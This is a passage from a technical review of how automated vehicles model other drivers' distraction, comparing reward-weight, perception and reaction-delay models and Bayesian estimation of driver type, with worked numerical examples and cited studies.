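It is hard to say what a latent vector stands for, and Zhou and colleagues object that methods that use one sacrifice interpretability. An engineer who wants to know how a distracted driver would respond to a merge can lower the collision weight in a reward function and run the model again, but a latent vector has no labelled collision weight to lower.

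Flexible models usually fit better, though the advantage over a more structured model can be small or absent. Qiu and colleagues compared methods for telling whether a car was changing lanes or staying in its lane. Fixed traffic rules were right 62 per cent of the time. A Transformer, the type of network behind large language models, reached 96.5 per cent, and their own system, which combines driving styles and a learned reward with neural networks, reached 97.0. When they tested the same models on HighD without retraining, the Transformer fell to 78.3 per cent and their system to 82.3. The networks had evidently learned some patterns that were specific to the Californian freeways in their training data.

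For an automated car that has to plan around a driver's reaction, a few named parameters are easier to check and correct than a latent vector. Latent vectors are more attractive when prediction is the only aim and there are many recordings from the roads where the car will drive.

### Signs of a badly chosen trait

A reward parameter is useless if the model predicts the same action for every type of driver in every situation the car will meet. A modeller can test for this by computing the predictions across a range of situations, including ones that the automated car could create. Attentive and distracted drivers would respond in much the same way to a car that holds back, so a modeller who tested only that case would see little reason to separate them.

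Using one parameter to represent two traits is a more dangerous mistake. When an automated car nudges into the lane, Sadigh and colleagues expect an aggressive, attentive driver to speed up and a distracted driver to carry on as before. Neither yields, so a model that records only whether the driver yields treats them alike.

The worked example can include a driver who is both attentive and aggressive. This driver has the attentive collision weight of 4 but a progress weight of 4 instead of 1. The table below gives the probability of braking, with an extra column for when the cars are almost touching and the risk of keeping speed has risen to 2.

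| Driver | Holds back (risk 0.1) | Edges in (risk 1) | Almost touching (risk 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 0.35 | 0.95 | over 0.99 |
| Distracted | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Aggressive and attentive | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

When the automated car edges in, the aggressive and distracted drivers brake equally often, so this reaction cannot distinguish them. But if the cars come closer, the aggressive driver almost always brakes, while the distracted driver keeps going about a quarter of the time. A model that put both into one "won't yield" type would make the automated car too cautious around aggressive drivers or not cautious enough around distracted ones. Telling them apart requires a second parameter or a third type, along with situations in which the two drivers are predicted to react differently.

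A missing type is harder to notice, because the probabilities of the available types always add up to 1. Suppose the car's model includes only the attentive and distracted types, and the car meets the aggressive driver while holding back. The driver keeps speed ten times in a row. If the ten choices are independent, the probability of this is about 1 per cent for an attentive driver, 3 per cent for a distracted one and 76 per cent for the aggressive one. The two-type model would therefore lean towards "distracted", even though the driver is watching the road closely.

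If drivers often do things that even the best-fitting type makes very unlikely, the modeller has probably left out a type or a feature. The belief alone would not reveal this mistake.

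## Deciding whether inattention belongs in the reward

A driver who is reading a message wants to avoid a crash as much as anyone else. They fail to brake because they have not seen the other car, so it is wrong to explain their behaviour by a smaller weight on avoiding collisions. Sadigh and colleagues recognise this when they describe the motorway encounter, writing that a distracted driver "might not realize" what the automated car is doing, but their equations assume that the driver sees the car and cares less about hitting it.

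One defence of putting inattention in the reward is that the automated car only has to forecast what another driver will do, so a wrong explanation does no harm if it gives the right probability of braking. A modeller can test this by comparing the reward model with models in which inattention changes what the driver perceives, how late they react or how randomly they choose. If all of these models give the same forecasts in every situation the car will meet, the choice between them is a matter of convenience.

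### What the driver perceives

An observation model describes what a person perceives of the true situation. In the formulas so far, the driver responds to the physical state x itself. With an observation model, the driver receives an observation o, which may leave out part of x, and responds to the situation as it appears:

P(u_H | x, θ) = Σ P(o | x) · P(u_H | o, θ)

The sum runs over everything the driver might perceive. An attentive driver and a distracted one can now have the same θ and differ only in P(o | x). (Sadigh and colleagues use the term "observation model" for something else, the exponential formula that links a driver's actions to θ.)

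Schmitt and colleagues built a model of this kind for lane keeping. It describes the car by its distance from the lane centre, its angle to the lane and the angle of its steering wheel. The driver perceives all three exactly while looking at the road. While looking at a display, the driver perceives only the wheel angle, through the hand on the wheel, and has to estimate the other two from the last look at the road and the steering since then. These estimates become less certain the longer the driver looks away.

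The reward has a driving part and a distraction part. The driving part penalises distance from the lane centre, sideways speed, steering angle and fast steering. The distraction part adds a fixed amount for each moment spent on another task, such as typing, and subtracts a fixed amount each time the driver's gaze switches. Inattention therefore belongs partly in the reward, because the value of the other task explains why the driver looks away. The observation model accounts for the driving errors that occur while the driver is looking away.

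Seven people drove on a public highway at four speeds between 80 and 110 km/h. Adaptive cruise control held the speed, so they could not slow down to compensate for looking away. In some periods they only drove, and in others they also read ones and twos from a display and typed them on a number pad. An eye tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers then predicted the driving in segments of about five seconds. On data not used for fitting, the median squared error in lane position was 0.0157 square metres (about 13 centimetres), compared with 0.0484 (about 22 centimetres) for a baseline that combined established models of steering and gaze.

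The difference was larger at speeds the models had not been fitted to. When the researchers fitted both models at 80 km/h and tested them at 110, the reward-based model's error was 0.0154, the same as at 80. The baseline's error rose from 0.029 to 0.084. A driver's wish to stay near the lane centre seems to carry over to a new speed better than a steering rule fitted directly to their movements.

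These results support the use of a reward function more than they support the observation model, because the baseline driver also lost sight of the lane when looking away. Nobody tested a version in which a distracted driver saw everything but cared less about lane position, which would be equivalent to the Berkeley approach. The study was also small, and lane keeping involves no reaction to another driver.

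In the study, an eye tracker supplied the driver's gaze, but in practice an automated car has no eye tracker on the driver in the next lane. It would have to treat that driver's gaze as part of the hidden internal state and infer it from how their car moves. The model also assumes, rather strictly, that a driver who looks away sees nothing of the road. Schmitt and colleagues note that someone reading the speedometer can still see some of it peripherally, and they suggest estimating the observation model from data too.

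### Late reactions

A simpler option is to leave the driver's reward and eyesight unchanged and delay their response, so that the driver acts on the situation as it was a little earlier. A glance away from the road lengthens the delay by the time left in the glance.

Suppose an automated car merges 10 metres ahead of a driver who is travelling 2 metres per second faster. The cars will collide after 5 seconds unless somebody reacts. A driver with a normal reaction delay of 1.15 seconds starts to brake after closing only 2.3 metres. A driver who has just begun a five-second look at a message starts to brake after 6.15 seconds, which is too late. Merging closer to this driver would leave them less time without making them react sooner.

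The 1.15-second figure comes from United Nations Regulation 157 (2020), which governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems and has been in force since January 2021. The regulation includes two models of a "competent and careful" driver, which help to decide whether a human could have prevented a crash. In the first model, the driver notices when a car in the next lane strays more than 0.375 metres from its lane centre. The driver then needs 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to begin braking. If a collision is less than two seconds away, the driver brakes at up to 7.6 metres per second squared.

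Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which a slower car cut in front of a driver, leaving out cases where the driver was distracted. For each event, they removed the driver's braking from the recorded motion and let the model respond instead. The first model generally braked later than the driver had, and it crashed in three of the events. The second model, which brakes in proportion to a graded estimate of danger, generally braked much earlier than the driver had.

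The comparison makes human drivers look better than they are, because the sample includes only near-crashes and so leaves out anyone who reacted too late and crashed. Even so, a careful driver should be able to do what 38 ordinary drivers did. If a fixed delay fits attentive drivers this badly, adding the length of a glance to it will not model distracted drivers accurately.

Waymo has also modelled attentive drivers, as a standard for judging its own cars. Waymo (2022) described a reference driver who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the conflict, and acknowledged that all real drivers look away sometimes. That model predicts when such a driver would react. In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model that also covers how the driver revises their beliefs and whether they brake, swerve or do both.

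In the research behind the newer model, the driver's delay comes out of the simulation instead of being set in advance. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) simulates a driver following another car at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds behind it. When the car ahead brakes hard, the modelled driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive it, partly because the eye cannot detect very slow growth in the car's apparent size. Evidence that the current plan is failing then builds for another 0.6 seconds, until it reaches the level that triggers a new plan. Moving a foot to the brake takes 0.2 seconds, for a total of 1.4 seconds. At 25 metres per second and one second behind, perception takes only about 0.2 seconds.

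A driver can strongly prefer to avoid collisions and still have one. In a simulator study at the University of Leeds, an oncoming car crossed into the driver's lane at a steep, medium or shallow angle. Most people avoided a collision at the steep and shallow angles, but most collided at the medium angle, where it was hardest to tell which way the other car would go. The modelled driver, which had a strong preference for avoiding collisions, collided in 82 per cent of the medium runs. When the researchers had the model evaluate ten times as many plans, the rate fell to 52 per cent without any change to the modelled driver's preferences. Someone who saw only the outcomes could have fitted a low collision weight to the human drivers and wrongly concluded that they cared little about avoiding a crash.

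The researchers tuned the model by hand on two kinds of conflict, including this one, so the close match is less impressive than it looks. They kept the same settings for a third kind, a car turning into the driver's path at a junction, and report that the model again came close to human behaviour. The model also missed some details, such as people in the Leeds scenarios steering earlier in shallow incursions than in steep ones.

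### More random choice

Distraction could also make a driver's choices noisier, which can be modelled by lowering β, the coefficient that multiplies every reward. In the earlier example, where the driver either brakes or keeps speed, halving β from 1 to 0.5 lowers an attentive driver's probability of braking from 0.95 to 0.82 when the automated car edges in. It raises that probability from 0.35 to 0.43 when the car holds back and the driver has no reason to brake.

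At β = 0, the driver brakes half the time whatever the automated car does. Noise sensibly describes small steering errors, which fall on both sides of the lane centre. But a driver who has not seen a car always makes the same error, driving on as if the road were clear.

### Where the forecasts part

We can use the same example to compare the small collision weight exactly with an observation model. The reward for braking is 0 and the reward for keeping speed is 1 − w_c × risk. A distracted driver, as Sadigh models one, has w_c = 1. Suppose the real driver has the attentive weight, w_c = 4, but fails to notice the automated car 66 per cent of the time.

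When this driver misses the car, they act as if the risk were 0 and brake with probability 0.27. When they notice the car edging in, they brake with probability 0.95. Overall, the probability of braking is

0.66 × 0.27 + 0.34 × 0.95 = 0.50

which is exactly what the small collision weight gives. When the automated car holds back, the two models give 0.30 and 0.29. It would take roughly 20,000 independent observations to tell those two numbers apart reliably. So far the defence of the small weight holds up very well.

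It fails when the automated car does something else. The table gives the probability of braking in four situations. In the last one, the automated car sounds a horn, so the driver is certain to notice it.

| Automated car | Small collision weight (w_c = 1) | Misses the car 66% of the time (w_c = 4) | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back (risk 0.1) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Edges in (risk 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
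| Edges in twice as far (risk 2) | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Edges in and sounds its horn (risk 1) | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

If the driver cares too little about collisions, a bolder move by the automated car gives them a stronger reason to brake and makes them more likely to do so. If most drivers have not seen the car, a bolder move has little effect, because it influences only the third who have, and nearly all of those would have braked anyway. The probability of braking then never rises above 0.52, however far the car moves in.

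A planner that uses the small weight would therefore predict that a driver who ignores a gentle nudge will probably yield to a harder one, putting the chance that the driver keeps going at 0.27 when the true figure is 0.48. It would also assign no benefit to sounding the horn, the only action in the table that works. Both errors lead the car to push harder when it should be getting the driver's attention.

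The error grows over time because a lapse of attention lasts. Suppose the automated car stays at risk 1 long enough for the driver to have four chances to brake. The model with the small weight treats these as four separate choices, so the probability that the driver never brakes is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. If a driver who doesn't notice the car at first continues not to notice it, the probability is 0.66 × 0.73⁴, or about 0.19. The planner therefore underestimates the danger by a factor of three, even though its forecast for any single moment of edging in was correct at the start.

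These numbers assume that a bolder move is no easier to notice, which could be wrong. A car looming at the edge of the driver's vision may well attract their attention. For the observation model to reach the 0.73 predicted with the small weight, the chance of missing the car would have to fall from 66 per cent to about 37 per cent. That seems possible for someone glancing at a dashboard screen but optimistic for someone with a phone in their lap. The horn is also idealised, since a driver may hear it without realising that it concerns them.

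A modeller can still defend the small weight for a car that only makes the kinds of moves on which the forecasts were tested. It is much harder to defend for a planner that searches freely over its own actions, because it will look for moves with a high predicted response, and the small weight exaggerates the response to bold moves.

### Attention as a choice of what to plan with

In that comparison, the modeller picked the chance of missing the car. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, tried to derive what people overlook from what they are doing. They treat attention as choosing which objects to consider when planning. An overtaking driver has to consider the car ahead and any car in the passing lane, but can ignore a car parked at the roadside because it doesn't change the best manoeuvre.

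Each possible subset of objects, C, has a score, and the driver is exponentially more likely to plan with a subset that scores higher:

P(C | x) ∝ exp(V(x, C) − |C| + Σ λ_i · n_i(C))

V(x, C) is the reward the driver will actually collect after planning as if only the objects in C existed. |C| is the number of objects in C, which stands for mental effort. The last term represents the driver's biases, where n_i(C) counts the objects of kind i in C, and λ_i is positive if the driver tends to notice that kind of object and negative if they tend to overlook it. For ice, λ_i might be positive for somebody who usually drives in North Dakota and negative for somebody from southern California. After choosing C, the driver plans as well as possible with it and keeps it until the end of the trip.

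The researchers assume that they know the reward and infer λ from the driver's actions. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward, on the assumption that people see everything.

Their first tests took place on a grid. The driver receives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, −10 for hitting a traffic cone, and −100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. Driving on ice carries no extra penalty, but with probability 0.4 the car slips to one side and may hit something. In one layout, a driver with full attention avoids both patches of ice. A driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice (λ = −10) crosses the first patch but not the second, and a driver with a strong bias (λ = −100) crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars.

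To test whether a reward function could imitate such a driver, the researchers simulated 100 trips by a driver with the moderate bias and fitted ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to them. The fitted driver noticed every object and had the true rewards for the goal, cones and parked cars. The fitting could add a bonus for driving on ice, or on ice between two cones, and adjust how random and how short-sighted the driver was.

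The best fit was poor. The original driver crossed two icy patches between cones about equally often, whereas the fitted driver crossed the first and largely avoided the second. The fitted driver was also much more erratic and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The fit had evidently included extra noise to account for some of the behaviour that the rewards could not explain.

The result does not rule out every reward function, because the researchers searched only a small family of them. A reward with a separate value for each action in each square could reproduce how often the driver took each action there. But it would describe only one driver on one grid, and it would be useless for prediction if the ice were moved.

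Banerjee and colleagues also checked which biases they could recover. They simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases, each making 125 trips over 25 layouts. The estimates matched the true values well for ice and cones, but not for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that V(x, C) outweighs most biases. The drivers therefore took parked cars into account almost regardless of λ, and their behaviour gave little evidence of its value. This is discouraging, because it makes the biases with the worst potential consequences the hardest to detect.

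It also points to a weakness in the theory as an account of phone use. V(x, C) depends on the true situation, so the driver has to take some account of an object before deciding to ignore it. That makes sense for someone watching the road and concentrating on part of it. But a driver looking at a phone misses the car alongside because it is out of view, however much it matters.

The second test used ten scenes from Waymo's public collection of recorded traffic, most of which involved merging, yielding or lane changes. Exact planning is too slow in such scenes, so the researchers hid vehicles from the input of a neural network that could already drive in simulation. In one motorway scene, they kept the network and the reward the same and changed only which vehicles were in the input. The network steered round a car ahead when it received data on every vehicle or on that car alone. When it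 received data only on a car behind, it drove straight for its goal and crashed.

The researchers then simulated 215 drivers, each of whom planned around just one other vehicle per trip. Each driver's biases affected the choice of vehicle, for example by favouring vehicles on a closing course. The method reliably recovered the biases from 80 nine-second trips per driver, or 12 minutes of driving. But the same model had generated all 215 drivers, so the test shows only that the method works when people behave as the model assumes. Banerjee and colleagues list testing it on human driving decisions as an important next step. Twelve minutes of data is easy to collect from a car's owner, but far more than an automated car can collect from a stranger.

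### What behaviour alone cannot settle

In the table, the response to the horn distinguishes a driver who does not care from one who has not seen. But someone who wants to explain the behaviour through the reward alone could add a feature that makes braking more valuable after a horn, and could do the same for every later discrepancy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this is always possible.

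They split a person into a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward into actions, including all of the person's mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function whatever, there is a planner that connects the two. Three extreme combinations fit every possible person:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces their actions regardless.
- The person values exactly what they do, with a reward of 1 for each action they take and 0 for every other, and the planner picks the best action.
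- The person hates exactly what they do, with a reward of −1 for each action they take, and the planner picks the worst action.

All three give perfect predictions but imply completely different things about what the person wants. Watching for longer does not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every state.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simpler of two theories that fit equally well, as scientists often do, fails here. The three extreme combinations are among the shortest descriptions of any person's behaviour. Reversing the sign of the reward, and having the planner reverse it back, adds almost nothing to the length of a description, so a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of human wishes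 and biases must be long, though this is hard to doubt.

An observer therefore needs assumptions that do not come from behaviour. One is that almost all drivers want to avoid a crash, and giving the distracted driver a weight of 4 builds this into the model. Gaze data help only if the observer assumes that people generally cannot respond to what they have not seen. Both assumptions are very safe. The theorem is a problem for an algorithm that starts with no assumptions about people, but modellers of drivers can start with these.

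The ambiguity affects forecasts only when the surroundings change, as they did when the automated car made moves for which the two models of the distracted driver gave different predictions.

If the assumed planner is only slightly wrong, the inferred reward may be only slightly wrong too. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied when this is true in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model gives the person's true probabilities and grows as the two differ. They found that, with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small divergence can produce a very large error in the reward. To construct such a case, however, they had to change the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

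The good news is a bound that holds under a condition called strong log-concavity:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

The bound holds only if the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least c. It also assumes that the data would identify the reward if the human model were correct. Under these conditions, any improvement in the human model tightens the guarantee on the reward.

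Experiments agreed with the bound. Simulated people on a grid underestimated how often they would slip, or thought too little about the future, and the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the divergence. Ten real people played a game where they had to land a spacecraft on a pad, whose position was the unknown reward parameter. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who took them for skilled pilots would tend to infer that the pad was closer to the crash sites than it was. The error shrank as the researchers moved the assumed model closer to how these people played.

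Inattentive driving is a less favourable case. In the two-action example, a model that assumes full attention and the correct weight of 4 diverges from the driver who misses the car 66 per cent of the time. The divergence is about 0.007 when the automated car holds back and 0.86 when it edges in, more than 100 times as much. The model is nearly right in quiet traffic but badly wrong in the close encounters that provide most of the information about w_c.

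The condition for the bound also fails for the driver who misses the car. As w_c rises, a driver who has seen the car becomes less likely to keep speed. But the driver misses the car so often that the overall probability of keeping speed levels off at about 0.48. A curve that falls and then levels off has to bend upwards somewhere, which the condition forbids. The result therefore does not cover inattention, though it may hold for many other human failings, such as short-sightedness.

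### When the robot works for the person

Suppose an automated car learns its driving style by watching its owner, who often uses a phone at the wheel and misses other cars 66 per cent of the time. If the car fits the noisily rational model to the owner's reactions when other cars edge in, it gets a collision weight, w_c, of 1 instead of 4. Braking is the better choice whenever the risk is above 1 / w_c, so the owner, when looking, would want to brake at any risk above 0.25, but the car would keep its speed until the risk reached 1. On every trip, even with a clear view, it would accept four times as much risk as the owner wants.

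The car would have treated a lapse in attention as something its owner wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann make the general point that a person who fails to reach a goal they could have reached did not necessarily want to fail. They also show that if a helper assumes nothing about how a person plans, then whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss. A stranger's failure to brake can expose a wrong forecast within seconds, but the owner's behaviour may never expose a wrong belief about their wishes in this way, because each new lapse looks like further evidence for that belief.

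Driver assistance raises the same problem in a milder form. Suppose a driver drifts towards the edge of the lane while entering an address. A system that explained the drift by a small weight on lane position would treat the driver as not minding, and would not intervene. In the model by Schmitt and colleagues, the driver still wants to be in the middle of the lane but has lost track of where the car is, so a small steering correction gives them what they want. The model also places a value on the other task, which helps the system allow for the fact that, on a straight, empty road, the driver may prefer to finish typing without a warning.

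An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and treat a deliberate choice as a lapse. A driver who moves towards the edge of the lane to give a lorry more room will not want the system to steer them back. Schmitt and colleagues warn that drivers switch off systems that intervene too often without good reason, and a system that is switched off cannot help with real lapses.

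## Estimating a driver's type from what the driver does

An automated car can estimate an unfamiliar driver's type the same way whether its model represents inattention in the reward function or in what the driver perceives. The calculation requires only a probability for each action the driver might take, and both models provide this.

### The update rule

If b(θ) is the car's current probability for type θ, Bayes' rule gives the new belief after the driver takes action u_H:

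b'(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(u_H | x, u_R, θ)

The car multiplies each type's old probability by the probability that a driver of that type would have acted this way. It then divides each result by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Sadigh and colleagues used this rule in 2016, and recent planners such as the one in *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* still do, with a separate belief for each nearby car.

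In the running example, an attentive driver brakes with probability 0.95 when the automated car edges in, and a distracted driver with probability 0.50. Suppose the car starts with a probability of 0.5 for each type. If the driver brakes, the probability of "attentive" becomes

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50) = 0.66

The same calculation gives the other results.

| Automated car | Driver's response | Probability of "attentive" |
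|---|---|---|
| Edges in | Brakes once | 0.66 |
| Edges in | Brakes twice | 0.78 |
| Edges in | Keeps speed once | 0.09 |
| Holds back | Brakes once | 0.55 |
| Holds back | Keeps speed once | 0.48 |

When the car edges in, a failure to brake changes the belief about the driver's type much more than braking does. An attentive driver fails to brake about one time in 20 and a distracted driver half the time, so one failure multiplies the odds of distraction by more than ten. Braking is common in both types, so it multiplies the odds of attentiveness by only 1.9, and it takes four braking responses to offset one failure. That factor could not exceed 2 even if attentive drivers always braked, because distracted drivers brake half the time.

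When the car holds back, the two types brake with probabilities of 0.35 and 0.29, so either response is weak evidence. With an attentive driver, it takes about 220 responses, on average, for the belief to rise from 0.5 to 0.9, which is nearly two minutes at two responses a second. If the car edges in, four or five responses are enough.

In the merging model in *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (Qi, Aori and colleagues, 2025), a driver's behaviour gives no information about their type until the automated car comes within a set distance. Before then, cautious and aggressive drivers both keep to a preferred speed. The model predicts the same acceleration for both, so the belief about the driver's type doesn't change.

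Estimates from passive observation can also be wrong. When the automated car did not try to provoke a reaction, Sadigh and colleagues' estimator sometimes classified distracted drivers as attentive and vice versa, even in simulations where the drivers followed the model exactly.

### Where the prior comes from

The prior is the belief before the driver has done anything. Qi and colleagues start at 0.5 for each type, which is convenient but far from the base rate for phone use. If 4.5 per cent of drivers are handling a device, as in the American roadside count, the prior for "attentive" should be about 0.955. One failure to brake then lowers the probability of "attentive" to 0.67, compared with 0.09 under the 0.5 prior, and a second failure lowers it to 0.16.

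The higher prior also lets the car merge sooner. In the milder of the earlier merging examples, the car should merge once the probability of distraction falls below 0.02. With the response probabilities used here, that takes two braking responses if the car starts from the base rate and seven if it starts from 0.5.

The prior can also depend on the time of day, since tiredness is a bigger concern late at night. A direct sighting of a phone changes the estimate much more. Suppose a camera flags a phone for 80 per cent of drivers who are holding one and for 2 per cent of those who are not. A flag then raises the probability of distraction from 0.045 to 0.65 before the driver has reacted to anything.

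With enough evidence the prior stops mattering, but a merging car may have to decide within a second or two. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) simulated an automated car turning left at a junction while an oncoming driver either went straight on or turned. The car's plan allowed for both possibilities until a set moment and then committed to one. When it committed after 0.33 seconds, it had only three or four observations of the driver's motion. The closest distance between the cars averaged 0.19 metres with a prior that favoured the driver's true intention, −0.76 metres with an even prior, and −1.55 metres with a prior that favoured the wrong intention. A negative distance means that the cars collided.

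The researchers then calculated the longest time the car could need to become 90 per cent confident, assuming the driver behaved as ambiguously as their true intention plausibly allowed. When the car waited that long before committing, the average closest distance was between 0.54 and 0.58 metres with all three priors. A bad prior now delayed the car instead of making it less safe. At the end of the simulation, the car was 5.25 metres from its destination with the wrong prior and 2.33 metres with the right one.

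The best initial assumption also depends on how easily evidence can correct it. In another simulation, a robot estimated how much a pedestrian cared about keeping clear of obstacles versus reaching a goal. The pedestrian had to walk around obstacles whichever mattered more. A robot that initially assumed a strong dislike of obstacles needed about 4.7 seconds to learn that the pedestrian mostly wanted to reach the goal. With a more moderate initial assumption, it could learn any of the alternatives in under 2.2 seconds.

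### How much behaviour to score

The update rule doesn't specify what counts as one action. It could be a tenth of a second of braking or a whole lane change, but the car has to update its belief before the manoeuvre is over. Dragan describes two ways to do this. The car can add up the probabilities of all the ways the driver's path might continue, which suits goals such as reaching for an object. Or it can assume that the driver plans only a short way ahead, and score that short stretch as if it were complete. The 2016 driving work used the second approach.

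Scoring short stretches of motion risks counting the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose the car scores the driver's last second of motion ten times a second. A single press of the brake then appears in ten updates, and if the car treats these as ten separate decisions, the probability of "attentive" rises from 0.5 to 0.998 instead of to 0.66. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), which tracks a driver's mental state after they take over from an automated system, limits this by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities over the window instead of adding them.

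A longer memory makes the estimate steadier and can reduce accuracy only slightly. Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026), in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, used the HighD recordings of German motorways to predict whether a driver would stay in lane, move left or move right. Their filter updates its estimate 25 times a second. As they lengthened its memory from a single frame to the whole recording, the more accurate of their two models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, while its prediction flipped much less often. With 0.4 seconds of memory, its prediction flipped about a third less often than that of a similar model that received the same frames all at once.

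The results come from a test set with as many lane changes as stretches of lane keeping, and the filter starts with equal probabilities for the three intentions. Drivers on a real motorway stay in lane most of the time, so starting with equal probabilities would produce more false alarms there. An intention to change lanes is also easier to study than attention, because the recording eventually shows whether the driver changed lanes.

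### How noise slows or rushes the belief

The amount of noise in the model determines how strongly the car reacts to a surprise. The table shows the earlier case in which the automated car edges in, starting from a prior of 0.5, with the rewards multiplied by different values of β.

| β | "Attentive" after the driver brakes | "Attentive" after the driver keeps speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (noisier) | 0.62 | 0.27 |
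| 1 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 2 (less noisy) | 0.67 | 0.005 |

Assuming less noise in the driver's behavior hardly changes how strongly braking indicates attentiveness, but it makes a failure to brake much stronger evidence of distraction. If real attentive drivers fail to brake one time in 20 and the model has β = 2, a single ordinary lapse will lead the car to assign a high probability to distraction, and it will take eight braking responses to cancel the effect.

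Planners that score acceleration directly are just as sensitive. Suppose cautious drivers slow down at 1 metre per second squared on average, aggressive drivers speed up at the same rate, and the car observes a driver slowing down at 0.5 metres per second squared. The probability that the driver is cautious rises from 0.5 to 0.73 if individual drivers vary around their type's average with a standard deviation of 1, and to 0.98 if the standard deviation is 0.5.

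The car can estimate the noise instead of fixing it. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, treat β as a measure of how well the model explains a person, and update a joint belief over β and θ. They suggest that this could be used to model "distracted", "cautious" and "aggressive" drivers. In their tests on recordings of 16 people walking, about ten values of β were enough. When people stepped around a coffee spill that was missing from the robots' model, a robot with a fixed, high β kept predicting that they would walk straight on, while one that estimated β began to predict a wider range of paths.

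This safeguard also takes time to work. Bajcsy and colleagues calculated how soon such a robot could become 90 per cent sure that its model did not explain a pedestrian's movement in a bookshop. Starting from an even prior, the robot needed between 0.9 and 2.7 seconds, even if the pedestrian moved in the most revealing way possible. It took longest in tight corners, where the walls left few possible paths. Starting with high confidence in the model increased the time further.

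### Evidence other than driving

If the automated car can see into the other car, it can multiply the belief by the probability of what it sees, as it does for braking. Suppose distracted drivers have their heads down 60 per cent of the time and attentive drivers 10 per cent. Seeing a lowered head would reduce the probability of "attentive" from 0.5 to 0.14, and a raised one would increase it to 0.69.

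Multiplying in this way assumes that gaze and braking are unrelated among drivers of the same type. But a distracted driver who happens to look up is more likely to brake than one who is still looking down. A car that counts the raised head and the braking as separate signs of attentiveness will overestimate the probability that the driver is attentive.

Glare and tinted windows often hide the driver's head. The car should then leave gaze out of the update, because a default value such as "looking ahead" would count as evidence. Kılınç and colleagues tested both options by deleting data about surrounding cars. When they deleted 80 per cent of it, the model that left out missing values was right 92 per cent of the time, while the same kind of model did much worse if it treated each missing car as an empty space. Their most accurate method filled each gap with the last known value. That works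 for a car's position, which changes smoothly, but it would be a poor guess for gaze, which can shift in a fraction of a second.

Additional evidence can make the estimate less accurate if the model represents it badly. One of Kılınç and colleagues' models was right 91.0 per cent of the time when it used only the driver's own speed and acceleration. Adding twelve measurements of the surrounding cars lowered its accuracy to 89.8 per cent, because the model could not represent so many quantities at once.

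### When attention lapses and returns

Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that the automated car may change θ by making a defensive driver more aggressive. But their model holds θ fixed, so old observations count as much as new ones. If a driver brakes ten times for the automated car, the probability of "attentive" reaches 0.998. If the driver then picks up a phone and stops responding, the probability of "distracted" passes 0.5 only after three failures to brake.

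The usual remedy is to assume that the driver may switch type between one observation and the next. If b is the probability of "attentive" and s is the probability of a switch, the car first calculates

b' = b(1 − s) + (1 − b)s

and then applies the update rule to whatever the driver does next. With s = 0.1 and no new evidence, a belief of 0.90 falls to 0.82 and then to 0.76, and it keeps drifting towards 0.5. This turns the model into a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random and the observer sees only its effects.

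With s = 0.1, a driver who has braked many times in a row has a probability of about 0.89 of being attentive, and a single failure to brake lowers it to 0.29. The probability can never rise above 0.89, however often the driver brakes for the car, so a planner that merges only when the probability of distraction is below 0.02 would never merge. In quiet traffic, where each observation provides little evidence, the belief stays around 0.5.

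Much of this loss comes from assuming that an attentive driver is as likely to become distracted as a distracted driver is to become attentive. Suppose the car updates its belief every half-second and a lapse lasts five seconds on average, so a distracted driver becomes attentive with probability 0.1 at each update. To keep 4.5 per cent of drivers distracted at any time, the probability that an attentive driver becomes distracted must be only about 0.005 per update. Without new evidence, the car's estimate of the probability that the driver is attentive then drifts towards 0.955 instead of 0.5.

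The switching probability also has to match the time between updates. A probability of 0.1 per second corresponds to about 0.011 per tenth of a second, so a car that updated every tenth of a second but still used 0.1 would discount past observations far too quickly. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) avoids this problem by using switching rates in continuous time. Its two hidden modes represent how demanding the driver finds the task, and it distinguishes the true mode from the detected mode because detection can be wrong.

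Kılınç and colleagues calculated their switching probabilities from recorded lane changes. Doing the same for attention would require recordings that show when drivers looked away. Other hidden quantities can change too. Fisac and colleagues let their belief about β even out between observations, and *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) allows both β and a person's goal to change.

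### Fast and slow hidden states

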